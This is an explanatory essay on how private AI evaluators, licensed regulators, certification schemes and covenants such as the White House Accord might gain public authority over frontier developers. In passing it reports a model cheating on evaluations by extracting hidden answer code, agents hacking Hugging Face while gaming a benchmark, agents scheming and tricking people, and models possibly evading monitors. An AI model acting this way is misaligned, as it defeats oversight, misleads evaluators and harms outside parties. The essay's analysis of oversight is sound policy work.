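# Covenants, evaluator licensing and authorising statutes: giving private AI governance public authority

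## What is private AI governance, and why does it lack public authority?

Private AI governance is the setting or checking of rules for artificial intelligence by bodies outside government, with or without a state's backing. Standards committees and insurers do this, as do a handful of specialist organisations that in recent years have begun testing the models of frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose systems. *On Private Governance*, an essay by the policy analyst Dean Ball in Hyperdimensional, argues that private governance need not mean governance by the AI industry, because a private body can involve other parts of society and several bodies can compete for the same job. Private bodies lack public authority unless a government grants it. Without it, they have no legal power to compel a developer to show them a model or to act on what they find.

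In June 2026 METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit that studies advanced AI systems, published its assessment of a new OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The assessment relied on OpenAI for access, some of the evidence and the threshold the model was judged against. OpenAI supplied the final model, a "railfree" version of it, and the raw chain of thought, which is the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. METR (2026) tried to measure the model's time horizon, which is the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that the model completes half the time. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested on the same setup. In one task it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. The time horizon was about 11.3 hours if cheating counted as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted as success, and METR regarded neither number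 as robust. METR still concluded that the model fell short of the "Critical" threshold for AI self-improvement in OpenAI's own safety policy, based partly on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and partly on benchmark scores from OpenAI.

METR also worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the post. METR says both sides informally understood that the review would look only for confidential material, and that it changed no conclusions because of the review. But OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions about risk that depended on non-public information. METR therefore tells readers not to treat the evaluation as "robust formal oversight". It still thinks the exercise was worth doing, because evaluators can try out methods this way without the friction of a formal oversight relationship.

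METR carried out an evaluation. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) uses "evaluation" to mean the empirical assessment of a system's safety properties, capabilities and risks. An evaluation does not need a pass mark, but an audit does, because it compares conduct with an existing written standard. An audit might check, for example, whether OpenAI ran the tests that its own policy promises. Verification checks a stated claim, such as how often a developer says its model refuses requests for help with nerve agents. Certification is a formal statement that a product or firm meets a standard, and outsiders may rely on it. People in the field use these words loosely, and one engagement can include several of the activities. Few standards exist for frontier AI, which limits what can be certified.

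### The evaluators and their terms

METR gets most of its money from donations, with many donors including foundations such as Schmidt Sciences and the Pew Charitable Trusts, and earns a little from a contract with the European AI Office. METR says it has accepted no funding from AI companies and cannot take donations from employees of frontier developers, though it uses a significant amount of free model access from the companies. Apollo Research looks for models that covertly work against their developers' intentions. Transluce examines, among other things, how well a developer's own tests capture deception and manipulation. Accenture, a consulting firm, is a different sort of evaluator because Anthropic pays for its work directly and the two companies already ran a joint business group, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*.

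All of them get access by agreement. OpenAI has let outside teams test early versions of its models since GPT-4, but much external testing came only shortly before release, on the finished model. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that this is too late. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while trying to cheat on a cybersecurity benchmark. That behaviour arose much earlier in development than when outsiders usually arrive. Apollo adds that some of the worst risks depend as much on a company's procedures as on the model, so testing the model alone will miss them.

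Developers have since given outside evaluators more access. In October 2026 Anthropic gave six METR employees office space, company hardware and internal tools broadly comparable to those of its own risk assessors, as reported in CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*. METR may publish without prior approval, subject to limited redactions in areas such as customer data and model architecture. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company cannot release everything relevant to safety because some of it would help malicious actors or competitors, so it shows the material to outsiders and lets them report evidence and conclusions.

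This is an improvement on the June arrangement, at least for METR, but it is at Anthropic's discretion. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, a summary of reporting by TechCrunch, describes a three-tier scheme in which METR alone holds the highest tier and SecureBio, a biosafety nonprofit on the lowest, needs Anthropic's permission to publish. Anthropic likens the scheme to bank supervision, where regulators station inspectors inside the largest banks. Like those inspectors, METR's researchers get a desk and a laptop inside the company. But a bank inspector works for an agency with statutory powers, and the bank cannot choose to do without one.

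OpenAI's version is narrower. In September its chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to match Anthropic's pledge. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced a pilot with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, a company that will analyse models during training. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes access to model checkpoints, source code and training data according to what each evaluation needs. Transluce gets six weeks on site, according to its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. In the view of NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), the pilot appears much more restrictive than the "employee level" access Altman had promised. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, is glad the pilot exists and thinks the partners credible, but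 agrees that it does not meet the pledge. He notes that OpenAI presents it as honouring the White House Accord, a voluntary agreement of September 2026 in which leading AI companies accepted independent outside assessment. If OpenAI did deliver less than Altman promised, no evaluator could hold him to it.

Being part of a government does not by itself give a testing body authority over AI developers. The US and UK government testing bodies, CAISI and the AI Security Institute, also work with OpenAI under voluntary agreements, as OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* explains. The AI Security Institute cannot compel disclosure, require changes to a model or block a release, according to *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026).

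Adan and colleagues separate authority over an evaluation's design (what to test and how to score it) from authority over its infrastructure (the computing power, data, funding and model access it runs on). Among the twelve African evaluation projects they studied, those that controlled the design but not the infrastructure were never more than partly independent. METR has far more resources than most of those projects, but it too designs its own tests and runs them on models that someone else can switch off. Even full independence would only free an evaluator to say what it thinks, without obliging anyone to act on it.

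### What would make their decisions legitimate?

An institution is legitimate in one sense if its decisions are rightful, and in another if the people they affect accept them as rightful. A private evaluator may be widely trusted without having any right to decide what risks the public should bear. A new regulator with a clear mandate from parliament may have that right even if few people trust it. Surveys can measure acceptance, but judging whether an institution deserves it requires an argument.

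Political scientists often divide that argument into three tests. Fritz Scharpf, writing about the European Union, distinguished input legitimacy, which depends on whether the people affected have a say in the rules, from output legitimacy, which depends on whether the rules solve the problem. Vivien Schmidt added throughput legitimacy, which depends on whether the process in between is open, fair and accountable.

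The GPT-5.6 Sol evaluation does poorly on input legitimacy because OpenAI wrote the threshold without public involvement. Its record on throughput is mixed. METR explained its methods and disclosed its constraints with unusual candour, but OpenAI could have blocked some of the conclusions. Output is the hardest to judge. Unelected expert bodies such as central banks usually defend themselves by their results, which AI evaluators cannot yet do with much confidence. METR's own estimates ranged from 11 hours to more than 270, and it says that a traditional pre-deployment evaluation cannot establish whether models are simply learning to evade their monitors.

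Rost applies a more demanding version of the input and throughput tests, asking whether an arrangement justifies its decisions publicly, in terms that the people subject to them could reasonably accept. He rates the frontier companies' voluntary commitments as "failing", because the companies define safety, choose the criteria and interpret the results. He rates the AI Security Institute as "strained", because ministers created it without legislation and its mandate shifted twice in 15 months. Rost acknowledges that these are one author's ratings, and the autumn's events have made part of his case out of date. He describes self-reporting as the only form of accountability the companies face, but METR can now publish from inside Anthropic. He is still right that no outside body can impose consequences on a company that performs poorly.

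### The technical and democratic deficits

A government could try to do all this work itself, but that has proved difficult. The first reason *Regulatory Markets* (Hadfield and Clark, 2026) gives is a technical deficit. (Gillian Hadfield is a professor at Johns Hopkins University; Jack Clark works at Anthropic, which has a stake in how AI is governed.) Legislatures and regulators struggle to turn broad demands into technical requirements, so the rules do not specify how a developer's system must perform. Canada's toy regulations, by contrast, are specific. A soft toy fails if its fabric, held at 45 degrees, ignites within one second of contact with a flame and the flame then travels 127 millimetres in seven seconds or less. No comparable rule defines when an AI system is "fair" or "robust". Governments have hoped that private standards bodies would fill the gap, but ISO/IEC 42001, an international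 standard for managing AI, leaves the detail to the company by requiring it to set its own objectives and document its progress towards them.

China does not fit this account easily. A Chinese technical standard requires a generative model to refuse at least 95 per cent of a set of questions it should refuse, and no more than 5 per cent of a set it should answer. A determined state can therefore set numerical thresholds, but it is unclear whether these are good ones. Hadfield and Clark say that the effect on the quality and cost of the systems remains unknown.

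Hadfield and Clark argue that leaving the detail to industry creates a democratic deficit, in which governments hand political trade-offs to private actors who answer to no electorate. Nineteenth-century engineers could write safety standards for steam boilers themselves because everyone agreed on the goal of preventing riverboat explosions. People disagree about what counts as discrimination, and in the rest of the economy legislators, judges and juries argue it out. For AI systems, the International Organization for Standardization has published statistical measures of bias. Citizens also cannot read such standards freely. Hadfield and Clark paid about $2,500 for fourteen of them and had to agree not to share them. They think more open committees would not remove the deficit, because private actors would still be making the choice.

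Frontier safety standards fall somewhere between boiler standards and bias standards. Hardly anyone wants a model that helps to build a biological weapon, but how much of that risk to accept in exchange for faster medical research is a political question. Anyone who sets a threshold for releasing a model is answering it.

Hadfield and Clark would have governments set the outcomes and license private regulators, whose services AI companies would have to buy. Ball starts from a similar premise, that nobody yet knows how to evaluate the safety of these systems, but he argues that private bodies should experiment first and the state can codify what works later. He prefers private bodies for this partly because they cannot imprison anyone. He concedes that his plan requires the public to trust the AI field with a great deal of power, and he wants transparency rules and government oversight of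 the private bodies. Ball and Hadfield and Clark therefore disagree largely about timing, and the right timing depends on how much harm could occur while the experiments run.

Waiting is also politically risky. Hadfield and Freedman warn in *What Markets Can and Can't Do for AI Governance* that voluntary self-regulation can look like accountability and so weaken support for binding rules. They consider delegation legitimate only when a government can grant and revoke the overseer's licence. Andrew Freedman runs Fathom, an AI governance organisation, and Ball published his essay as he took up a consulting role there, so neither is disinterested.

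### Five ways to confer authority

Governments in other fields have several instruments for giving private bodies a public role, or for binding companies to private checks.

| Instrument | What it is | Everyday example | Deficit it addresses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covenant | A formal written agreement in which companies accept stated duties towards a government, an evaluator or each other. Courts may or may not enforce it. | A business loan under which the borrower promises to limit its debts and show the bank its accounts | Mainly technical: people who know the systems write the detail. It helps with the democratic deficit if a government is a party. |
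| Licence | Official permission to do a job, on conditions, which the state can suspend or withdraw | A doctor's licence to practise | Both: the state tests competence and sets the conditions. |
| Registration | Entry on an official list, usually with duties of disclosure and conduct but a lighter test of competence | An English café's registration with the local council before it opens | Democratic, and only weakly: the public learns who does the checking. |
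| Designation | A government's formal recognition that a body qualifies for a role, which others may still perform | The US government's recognition of certain college accreditors, whose approval opens the way to federal student aid | Mainly technical: buyers and courts learn which checkers are competent. |
| Authorising statute | A law that gives a private body a public role and sets its duties, limits and supervision | The British law under which private garages carry out the annual roadworthiness test on cars | Mainly democratic: elected legislators decide what the private body may do. |

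The five instruments overlap in practice. For example, a statute often creates the licence. A covenant needs no legislation, so it is the quickest to arrange and often the easiest to leave. Anthropic's terms with METR come closest to a covenant. None of the five produces the missing technical standards by itself, so an official who licenses evaluators still has to tell a good test from a bad one.

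### Liability and preemption

Companies can face legal consequences for harm without any of these instruments. Tort law lets an injured person sue the party responsible for compensation. In negligence, the most familiar tort, the claimant has to show that the defendant owed a duty to take care, fell below the standard of care, and so caused the injury. The standard of care is the level of caution that a court expects of a reasonable person or firm in the same position. Industry custom is evidence of that standard but does not settle it. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), an American appeals court held tugboat owners liable for lacking working radios, although the industry had no general custom of carrying them.

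Hadfield and Freedman note that plaintiffs are already suing AI developers over chatbots and self-harm. In such a case, the developer might cite an outside evaluation as proof of care, or the claimant might cite a warning in it that the developer ignored. Private findings therefore have some indirect force even though nobody has to obey them, but this force takes effect only after the injury, and a claimant must first learn that the finding exists. Legislators can also create a safe harbour, a rule that reduces or removes liability for those who meet stated conditions, such as submitting to an approved evaluator.

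Under the US doctrine of preemption, federal law can displace state law. Congress can do this expressly, or a court can infer that it has, for example because a company could not obey both laws at once. This matters because states, including California, have moved ahead of Congress in regulating frontier AI. A federal statute could add to the states' rules or displace them, along with any licences the states had given evaluators.

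## How would a market of licensed private regulators work?

In December 2019, Hadfield and Clark first circulated their proposal for what they call a regulatory market. A government decides what result it wants, licenses several private regulators that can show they achieve it, and requires every company in the field to buy oversight from one of them. The regulators can be businesses or nonprofits. They would have more power than METR has today, because the government would authorise them to impose requirements on their client companies and collect fines.

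Self-driving cars are a simple example. The government first sets an outcome, either a number, such as a maximum accident rate, or a principle, such as maintaining public confidence in road safety. Organisations that want to regulate car companies apply for a licence, and the government checks whether their methods achieve the outcome. Each car company must then sign up with a licensed regulator of its choice, and can switch later. The regulator might demand data from the vehicles and use machine learning to spot driving that raises the risk of a crash. The government tracks accidents and works out how far each regulator is contributing to them. If a regulator's results fall short, the government can attach conditions to its licence, suspend it or revoke it.

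The regulators compete on cost and efficiency but are not supposed to compete on safety, because the licence sets the same safety level for all of them. Hadfield and Clark expect the competition to draw money and engineers into new ways of checking AI systems, which they think a public agency would not develop. But a regulator that competes on price has little reason to do better than its licence requires, so a badly chosen accident threshold would do lasting damage.

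Public officials set the outcome through ordinary public processes, and the private regulators choose only how to achieve it. The state can withdraw the licence of a regulator that fails to do so. For these reasons, Hadfield and Clark think this kind of delegation avoids the democratic deficit they see in industry standards bodies.

Goals and methods are harder to separate when people disagree about the goal. In another of Hadfield and Clark's examples, seven regulators check whether facial recognition treats demographic groups alike. Three audit the training data, three run statistical tests on the system's outputs, and one puts test cases to a jury-like panel. Choosing between these methods is partly a choice about what fairness means. Hadfield and Clark leave that choice to each government, which licenses only the regulators whose methods it trusts. In the example, Canada accepts all seven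 regulators, Japan rejects the one that uses a jury, and the United Arab Emirates rejects the three that audit training data. A company that hires one of the statistical testers can sell in all three countries, even though they have not agreed on a common standard.

### Red-teaming for biological weapons

Hadfield and Clark also apply the model to frontier AI, to stop models from helping people make biological weapons. Licensed companies would sell red-teaming, in which testers attack a model to find out what harmful help they can get from it. A government would announce when it expected to license these companies and the date by which every frontier developer must have a paid contract with one. It would appoint experts to judge applicants against a general principle. Roughly, an applicant's testing must justify high confidence that even state-of-the-art attacks on a model would not make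 terrorists better at producing dangerous toxins. The experts would decide what "high confidence" and "state-of-the-art" mean, and would review licensees often at first. More specific requirements, including numerical ones, could follow. Hadfield and Clark expect today's nonprofit evaluators either to attract much larger donations or to become companies with investors.

The bioweapons principle is a much weaker outcome for judging regulators than an accident rate. Cars crash often enough for a government to compare regulators by counting crashes, but it can't rank red-teaming companies by the number of biological attacks their clients' models made possible, and waiting for enough attacks to compare would be unacceptable. The expert group therefore has to judge the quality of the testing itself, which is technical work of the sort governments find difficult. The experts also have to decide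 what counts as "high confidence", and so how much risk to accept, which is a political question.

Frontier AI may also have too few developers to support a market. Hadfield and Clark warn that two or three companies cannot sustain competition among regulators, since each regulator needs several clients and must be at risk of losing them. They suggest limits on market share and rules that make it easier to switch regulators. Those measures would spread existing clients more evenly but would not create new ones.

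### Ball's opt-in version

Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, names regulatory markets as one of his largest sources of inspiration but makes participation voluntary rather than compulsory. A developer may opt in to certification by a licensed private body, which publishes technical standards for safety and security and audits the developer once a year. In return, the developer gets a safe harbour from tort liability for harm that customers cause by misusing its models. A developer that does not opt in remains subject to the ordinary law.

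Ball defends this reward by comparing AI with older technologies. If a fraudster uses the telephone to cheat thousands of people, the victims cannot sue the phone company. Ball thinks AI will become just as basic to the economy, and that no company could afford to pay for everything people do with it. He also doubts that juries can settle technical questions on which experts disagree. In an essay for Hyperdimensional, he argues that a developer that discovers an unlikely danger, expensive to fix and unknown to anyone else, has a reason to keep quiet, because it can later tell a court that the danger was not reasonably foreseeable.

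The telephone comparison is imperfect because phone companies do not vet what callers say, whereas an AI developer can train its model to refuse dangerous requests and can watch for people who make them. Ball himself lists such monitoring among the safeguards that frontier governance should encourage.

Ball does limit the shield. A developer loses it by being reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent, and remains subject to civil rights and consumer protection statutes. It also stays liable for harm from its own use of its models, for example if a model escapes from internal testing and injures outsiders. On that reading, OpenAI would have had no protection when its agents broke into Hugging Face. Ball is willing to narrow the shield further, perhaps to incidents with less than $500 million in property damage. Under the proposal in his Hyperdimensional essay, developers get more protection,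 since certification removes all tort liability in the state.

Ball also drops the government-set outcomes, at least at first. The private bodies write the standards, and lawmakers might set targets later, such as a number of incidents involving injury or property damage, once they have enough data. Hadfield and Clark rely on government-set outcomes to make the delegation legitimate. Without them, its legitimacy depends entirely on the public body that issues the licences.

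That body would be a commission. In the federal version, some seats would go to officials such as the director of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), and Congress and the president would fill the others, ideally with people from outside government. A state could reserve seats for its attorney general and the leaders of its public research universities. The commission would approve or reject private bodies that apply to certify developers. It would also audit and re-license each approved body periodically, investigate any it suspects of negligence, and revoke their licences.

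Ball wants these powers to be strong but narrow. The commission would have no broad rulemaking power, and in his ideal version it would judge applicants only on their technical ability to do the certification they propose. This is meant to keep politics out. It also means the commission could reject a certifier for testing badly but would have little say over how much risk the certifier's standards allow. Ball expects certifiers to need staff from the AI industry, some with a financial stake in the companies they check. He suggests making staff sell such holdings, barring recent industry employees from certifiers' boards and capping the proportion of staff with an industry background.

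### Companies A and B

Certifiers that compete for clients may attract them by being lenient. Ball tries to prevent this with a rule that all of a certifier's clients lose their protection if its licence is revoked. Suppose Companies A and B both choose Private Regulator C, the most lenient on the market. B's models cause a major harm, and the commission revokes C's licence after finding that C oversaw B negligently. A loses its protection too, although it did nothing wrong. Ball calls the rule "a blunt instrument", but a company that foresees this outcome has a reason to avoid C from the start.

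The strength of that reason depends on the numbers. Suppose, using invented figures, that C saves A $20 million a year compared with a stricter certifier that runs no risk of losing its licence. Each year there is a 5 per cent chance that one of C's clients causes a harm serious enough to investigate, and the commission revokes C's licence in half of those cases. A then has a 2.5 per cent chance each year of losing its protection. Leaving C would make financial sense only if going unprotected would cost A more than $800 million.

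For the rule to work, A also has to know that C is lax. In the Hyperdimensional version of the example, where the developers are Ganthropic and BlopenAI, a critic has published blog posts about their certifier. But investigators uncover its handshake deals with Ganthropic only after an attacker has stolen the data of hundreds of millions of users. A stricter certifier must also exist and have room for A. The harm must be visible, and the commission must be able to trace it to poor oversight, which is easier for a data theft than for a danger that nobody notices for years. Finally, the commission must be willing to punish bystanders, which gets harder as C's share of the industry grows.

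The loss of protection must also last long enough to hurt developers. The Hyperdimensional example weakens its author's case here, because BlopenAI, which did nothing wrong, finds another certifier. If that takes a few weeks, A risks little by staying with C while C is cheap. A long wait before recertification would deter more, but it would also make switching harder, and the regulators in Hadfield and Clark's market compete only if their clients can switch easily. The heaviest penalty falls on the developer that caused the harm, because other certifiers may refuse to take it on, but that developer already had good reasons to avoid a disaster.

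### Fathom's model legislation

Fathom turned these ideas into model legislation. Ball was a fellow there, but he wrote in Hyperdimensional that he had not drafted or reviewed any bills. Fathom says philanthropists fund it and that it takes no donations from corporations, including frontier developers.

The first version, in 2025, called the certifiers multistakeholder regulatory organisations (MROs). Fathom wanted them to include a wide range of stakeholders, for fairness and balance. A state's attorney general would license the MROs, which would certify that developers followed best practices for preventing personal injury and property damage. A certified developer would get an affirmative defence, which can defeat a claim even if the claimant's allegations are true. The attorney general could revoke a negligent MRO's licence, much as in Ball's scheme.

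Under California's bill SB 813, the attorney general would designate private panels, called MROs, for three years at a time, based largely on each applicant's own plan for reducing risks such as cyberattacks and "malign persuasion", according to the legislation tracker LegiPlex. *McNerney Introduces Bill to Establish Safety Standards for Artificial Intelligence*, from Senator Jerry McNerney's office, says the panels would also devise the safety standards. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the scientists behind modern AI, signed a letter of support, reproduced in Content Engine's *Prominent AI Scholars Back Private Governance Model in California*.

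SB 813's legal protection for certified developers shrank within weeks. The March text gave civil immunity for harms caused by a certified model, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025). By May the bill offered only a rebuttable presumption of reasonable care, according to the California Senate Appropriations Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025), so a court would assume that a certified developer had been careful unless the claimant proved otherwise. The bill then stalled. Axios' *Bill spotlight* (2025) reported that Fathom planned to bring back a refined version with a different type of legal protection in 2026.

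By then Fathom had also replaced MROs with independent verification organisations (IVOs) in its *Independent Oversight Marketplace for AI*, written in mid-2025 while Congress was debating a freeze on state AI laws. A government would now set the goals for safety and risk, and IVOs would develop technical criteria to measure whether a company had met them. IVOs would consist of subject experts independent of industry and government, rather than the wide range of stakeholders MROs would have drawn on. The public would therefore have input through the government's goals instead of the certifier's membership, which brought Fathom's proposal closer to Hadfield and Clark's and further from Ball's.

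Tort protection became optional for states. Fathom has since described the legal benefit as either a rebuttable presumption or supporting evidence in a lawsuit, and has also cited the commercial value of a trusted certificate. It has also widened the list of harms that IVOs might check for, which now includes suicide risk, data privacy and accessibility.

Some of the bills have changed less than Fathom's account of the model. Bills in the Ohio Legislature and the Virginia General Assembly define an IVO's job as checking models against "standards reflecting best practices for the prevention of personal injury and property damage". That is close to what Fathom wrote about MROs, and the applicant still names the risks it intends to check. Requiring only that IVOs follow best practices and prevent injury is very general, and it leaves private bodies to make many of the choices that Hadfield and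 Clark wanted elected governments to make.

SB 813 returned in January 2026 with IVOs and a proposed state standards commission (BillSponsor, *California Senate Bill 813*). On August 30 the Assembly passed it by 67 votes to 6, and the Senate agreed to the Assembly's changes without opposition (LegiScan, *CA SB813*). The final text directs the state to set up a framework for qualifying and designating IVOs (ISE Magazine, *California Legislature Passes AI Safety Bill Establishing Independent Verification Framework*). By then, Connecticut had authorised a voluntary pilot.

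### Leicht's objections

In *Three Notes on Dean Ball's 'Private AI Governance'*, the policy writer Anton Leicht supports private governance in general but finds three problems with Ball's design. The most serious is that a developer may have no reason to opt in if it believes it is about to release a system that will transform the world. It may not care about lawsuits that would arrive years later, when it expects the world to have changed completely. Leicht accepts that such cases are a small share of plausible futures, but he thinks they account for many of the ways AI could go really wrong.

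A government can escalate to preventive measures before a release, but Ball's private bodies have little standing to confront a developer that does not want their certificate. Leicht concludes that governments would have to keep their own experts anyway. He worries that they would not, because private bodies would have taken over the everyday problems that give politicians a reason to pay for expertise.

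Fathom has since moved closer to his position on the opt-out, without mentioning him. *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream*, which Fathom published in June 2026, argues that participation should be mandatory where the stakes are catastrophic, as with biological weapons or loss of control over an AI system. It would stay voluntary for ordinary harms to people and property. Fathom also admits that a competitive marketplace suits the voluntary tier better than the mandatory one. Mandatory participation would stop developers from opting out, but it would not give the government its own experts. Hadfield and Clark accept that a government needs more in-house expertise to oversee private regulators, but their scheme has no way to make it pay for that expertise.

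Leicht's next objection is about national security. A government that treats frontier models as strategic assets might exempt them from private oversight, on the grounds that private evaluators cannot keep secrets or would slow development. Favoured developers would then escape the standards that bind everyone else, or most of the important work would happen outside the private system. Alternatively, the government might require evaluators to meet expensive security standards. Leicht prefers this option, but it would keep new evaluators out of the market and let the government quietly choose which evaluators survive.

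Leicht records no reply from Ball on this point. Anthropic's arrangement with METR suggests a partial reply. An evaluator that works in the developer's offices does not have to build its own secure facility, so a small evaluator could afford to work this way. But it would then depend on the developer, and the arrangement would not help if a government declared a model exempt.

The last objection is that Ball's scheme gives its supporters a reason to leave tort law as it is, even if, like Ball, they think it works badly, because developers will join only if ordinary tort law frightens them. Ball replied in a comment that he "rejects the casino" of seemingly random liability. Leicht finds this position fair in theory but says the proposal does the opposite, because it preserves that liability so that developers will join the scheme to escape it. Companies working on the next new technology,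 for which nobody has yet set up a certification scheme, would still face it.

I think Leicht is right about the incentive.

An opt-in scheme has to reward developers for joining, and that reward would shrink if a legislature fixed tort law. Ball accepts that if developers got only a rebuttable presumption, some might well decline to join. Fathom has moved towards such a presumption anyway, and hopes that market advantage and easier access to insurance will help draw developers in. Hadfield and Clark's version does not depend on bad tort law, because developers would have to buy oversight whatever the courts did, but it does need a legislature willing to impose that requirement.

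## What can a covenant bind AI companies to do?

A covenant is ordinarily a written agreement that a company makes with someone else, but people who write about AI use the word loosely. *The Covenant Framework* (Salsali, 2026) applies it to a technical layer for governing software agents, and *The Covenant* (Howlett, 2026) to a proposed protocol through which machines would trade with one another.

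The closest thing to a covenant in recent AI policy is the proposed Mutually Agreed Pacing Framework. Lawmakers from New York, Illinois and California have asked frontier developers to set it up, according to a press release from the California State Senate. The companies would negotiate it jointly, third parties would verify it, and it would apply while governments worked on their own laws. *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (New York State Assembly, 2026) attributes the sponsors' alarm to AI agents that had schemed to cheat on tests, hacked companies and tried to trick people into installing malicious software.

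A bank that lends to a business faces a simpler version of the same problem, since it needs the borrower to keep its promises after it has the money. Loan agreements usually contain five things that turn a promise into an obligation:

- Named parties: the borrower owes the duty, and the bank has the right to insist on it.
- Measurable duties, such as keeping debt below three times annual earnings.
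- An outside check, usually by an auditor who signs the accounts.
- A remedy: if the borrower breaks the terms, the bank can demand its money back early.
- A limit on exit: the borrower cannot cancel the agreement without repaying the loan.

Government lawyers negotiate agreements like this with companies too. The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS) can let a foreign investment go ahead on conditions that protect national security. A former CFIUS negotiator, writing in Homeland Security News Wire's *Trump's AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*, explains that by law these conditions must be effective, verifiable, monitorable and enforceable. In 2024 the committee disclosed a $60 million penalty against T-Mobile for breaching the agreement it signed to merge with Sprint. T-Mobile had failed to prevent unauthorised access to sensitive data and had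 not reported some of that access promptly.

### How the law enforces a promise

American courts will normally enforce a promise as a contract only if the other side gave something in return and the terms are clear enough for a judge to tell whether someone broke them. A safety pledge on a company's website usually meets neither condition. A signed agreement between a developer and an evaluator could meet both, but the usual remedy is money to cover the other party's loss. If a developer shut METR out of its offices in breach of contract, METR might lose only some free model access. The people at risk from the untested model would stand to lose much more, but the damages would not normally cover their losses because they did not sign the agreement.

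The parties can agree in advance on a sum to be paid for a breach, but courts refuse to enforce one that works as a punishment instead of a reasonable estimate of the loss. A judge can also order a company to do what it promised, but judges are reluctant when they would have to supervise the work for months, as they would with a promise to give access to a model in training.

People can sometimes enforce a contract that others made for their benefit. They have to show that the parties intended to give them that right, which is difficult when a government made the contract to benefit the public. In *Martinez v. Socoma Companies* (1974), companies had taken federal money and promised to hire unemployed residents of East Los Angeles. The residents sued when the companies did not provide the jobs. California's Supreme Court ruled against them because the contracts served a public purpose and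 gave residents no right to damages. An AI covenant could avoid this result by stating who may sue, such as a state attorney general.

Even without a contract, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can use consumer-protection law against a company whose claims are likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their choice. In 2012 Facebook settled FTC charges that it had deceived users about their privacy. It paid no fine then, but the settlement became a binding order, and in 2019 Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion for violating it. An AI company that advertised independent testing it had stopped doing would run a similar risk. Consumer-protection law is therefore good at catching developers that lie about their safety practices, but it is poor at holding them to those practices, because a company that openly announces it is dropping a promise has deceived nobody.

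California's SB 53, a 2025 law, requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation. They can rewrite the framework, but must publish any material change and their reasons for it within 30 days.

### The White House Accord on Super Intelligence

On September 29, 2026, President Trump and six technology executives from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and Elon Musk's xAI signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence", Trump's preferred term, here means AI in general (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #83*). Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, and Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, attended the meeting but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord*.

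The Accord describes four layers of control, quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*. A company would monitor its models during training and deployment for dangerous capabilities and for alignment, meaning whether they behave as intended. An internal team would check that this monitoring works, and an independent external auditor or evaluator would check it again. An independent board committee would receive the reports and make sure the company fixed any problems.

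These are sensible controls, similar to those at banks, but the commitment to them is weakly worded. The signatories "believe" that each company "should" implement the four layers. The former CFIUS negotiator says any government lawyer would strike out both words, because nobody could ever show that a company had breached them. He finds "will" only where the companies promise to meet regularly to set standards and best practices. He slightly understates the commitment, since the signatories also describe their companies as "committed to doing this". But they do not say to whom, and nobody gains a right to hold them to it.

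The document carries no legal weight, as Eastland reported in *Trump backs independent AI audits in shift toward stronger safety measures*, though Trump called it "morally binding". It also states no consequences for a company that ignores it, according to The News International's *Can Trump's voluntary AI safety agreement be enforced?* (2026). Eastland describes the Accord as an attempt to sidestep new government rules, so the companies may hope for something in return. Any such exchange would be political, because Trump made no promise in the document to hold off regulation. The signatories also accepted that it might later make sense to write the four layers into law.

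On December 3 the White House added dates, as CNA reported. The companies agreed that by December 31, 2026, they would form the internal team, hire an external auditor to monitor model safety, and announce a process for putting internal controls in place. Minimum standards for those controls are due by January 31, 2027. The companies will also "aim to" have the board committee meet by then to review compliance.

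The dates make the Accord easier to check. From January anyone can ask Meta who its auditor is, and a refusal to answer would be informative. But the announced milestones do not specify the auditor's qualifications, its access or its right to publish, so a company could meet the deadline by hiring a firm with little experience of frontier models and showing it very little. The auditors are also due a month before the minimum standards, so unless the companies finish the standards early, the auditors will start work without agreed standards to audit against.

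### Embedded evaluators and the dropped pause pledge

The promises about embedded evaluators are more specific than the Accord, but they began informally. On September 12, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei published an essay urging the industry to slow down and cooperate on safety, and Anthropic committed to letting outside evaluators work inside the company. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google And SpaceXAI Sued Over Alleged Deal* (2026) reproduces a post from the same day in which Sam Altman praised the idea of evaluators with "employee-like access" and wrote "we will do the same".

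"Employee-like" access is hard to measure because employees see very different things. Anthropic later chose a more useful standard, the tools its own risk assessors use. Critics think OpenAI's pilot fell short of employee-like access, but OpenAI could reply that many of its employees see less than its evaluators will. A covenant would have specified which systems evaluators could access, how many evaluators there would be, how long they could stay and what they could publish.

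Evaluators can at least check part of the promise themselves, since they know when a developer has refused them something. Their contracts determine whether they can tell the public, and those contracts can favour the developer. In METR's June evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, the part of the arrangement that a court might enforce protected OpenAI, while METR had only an informal understanding.

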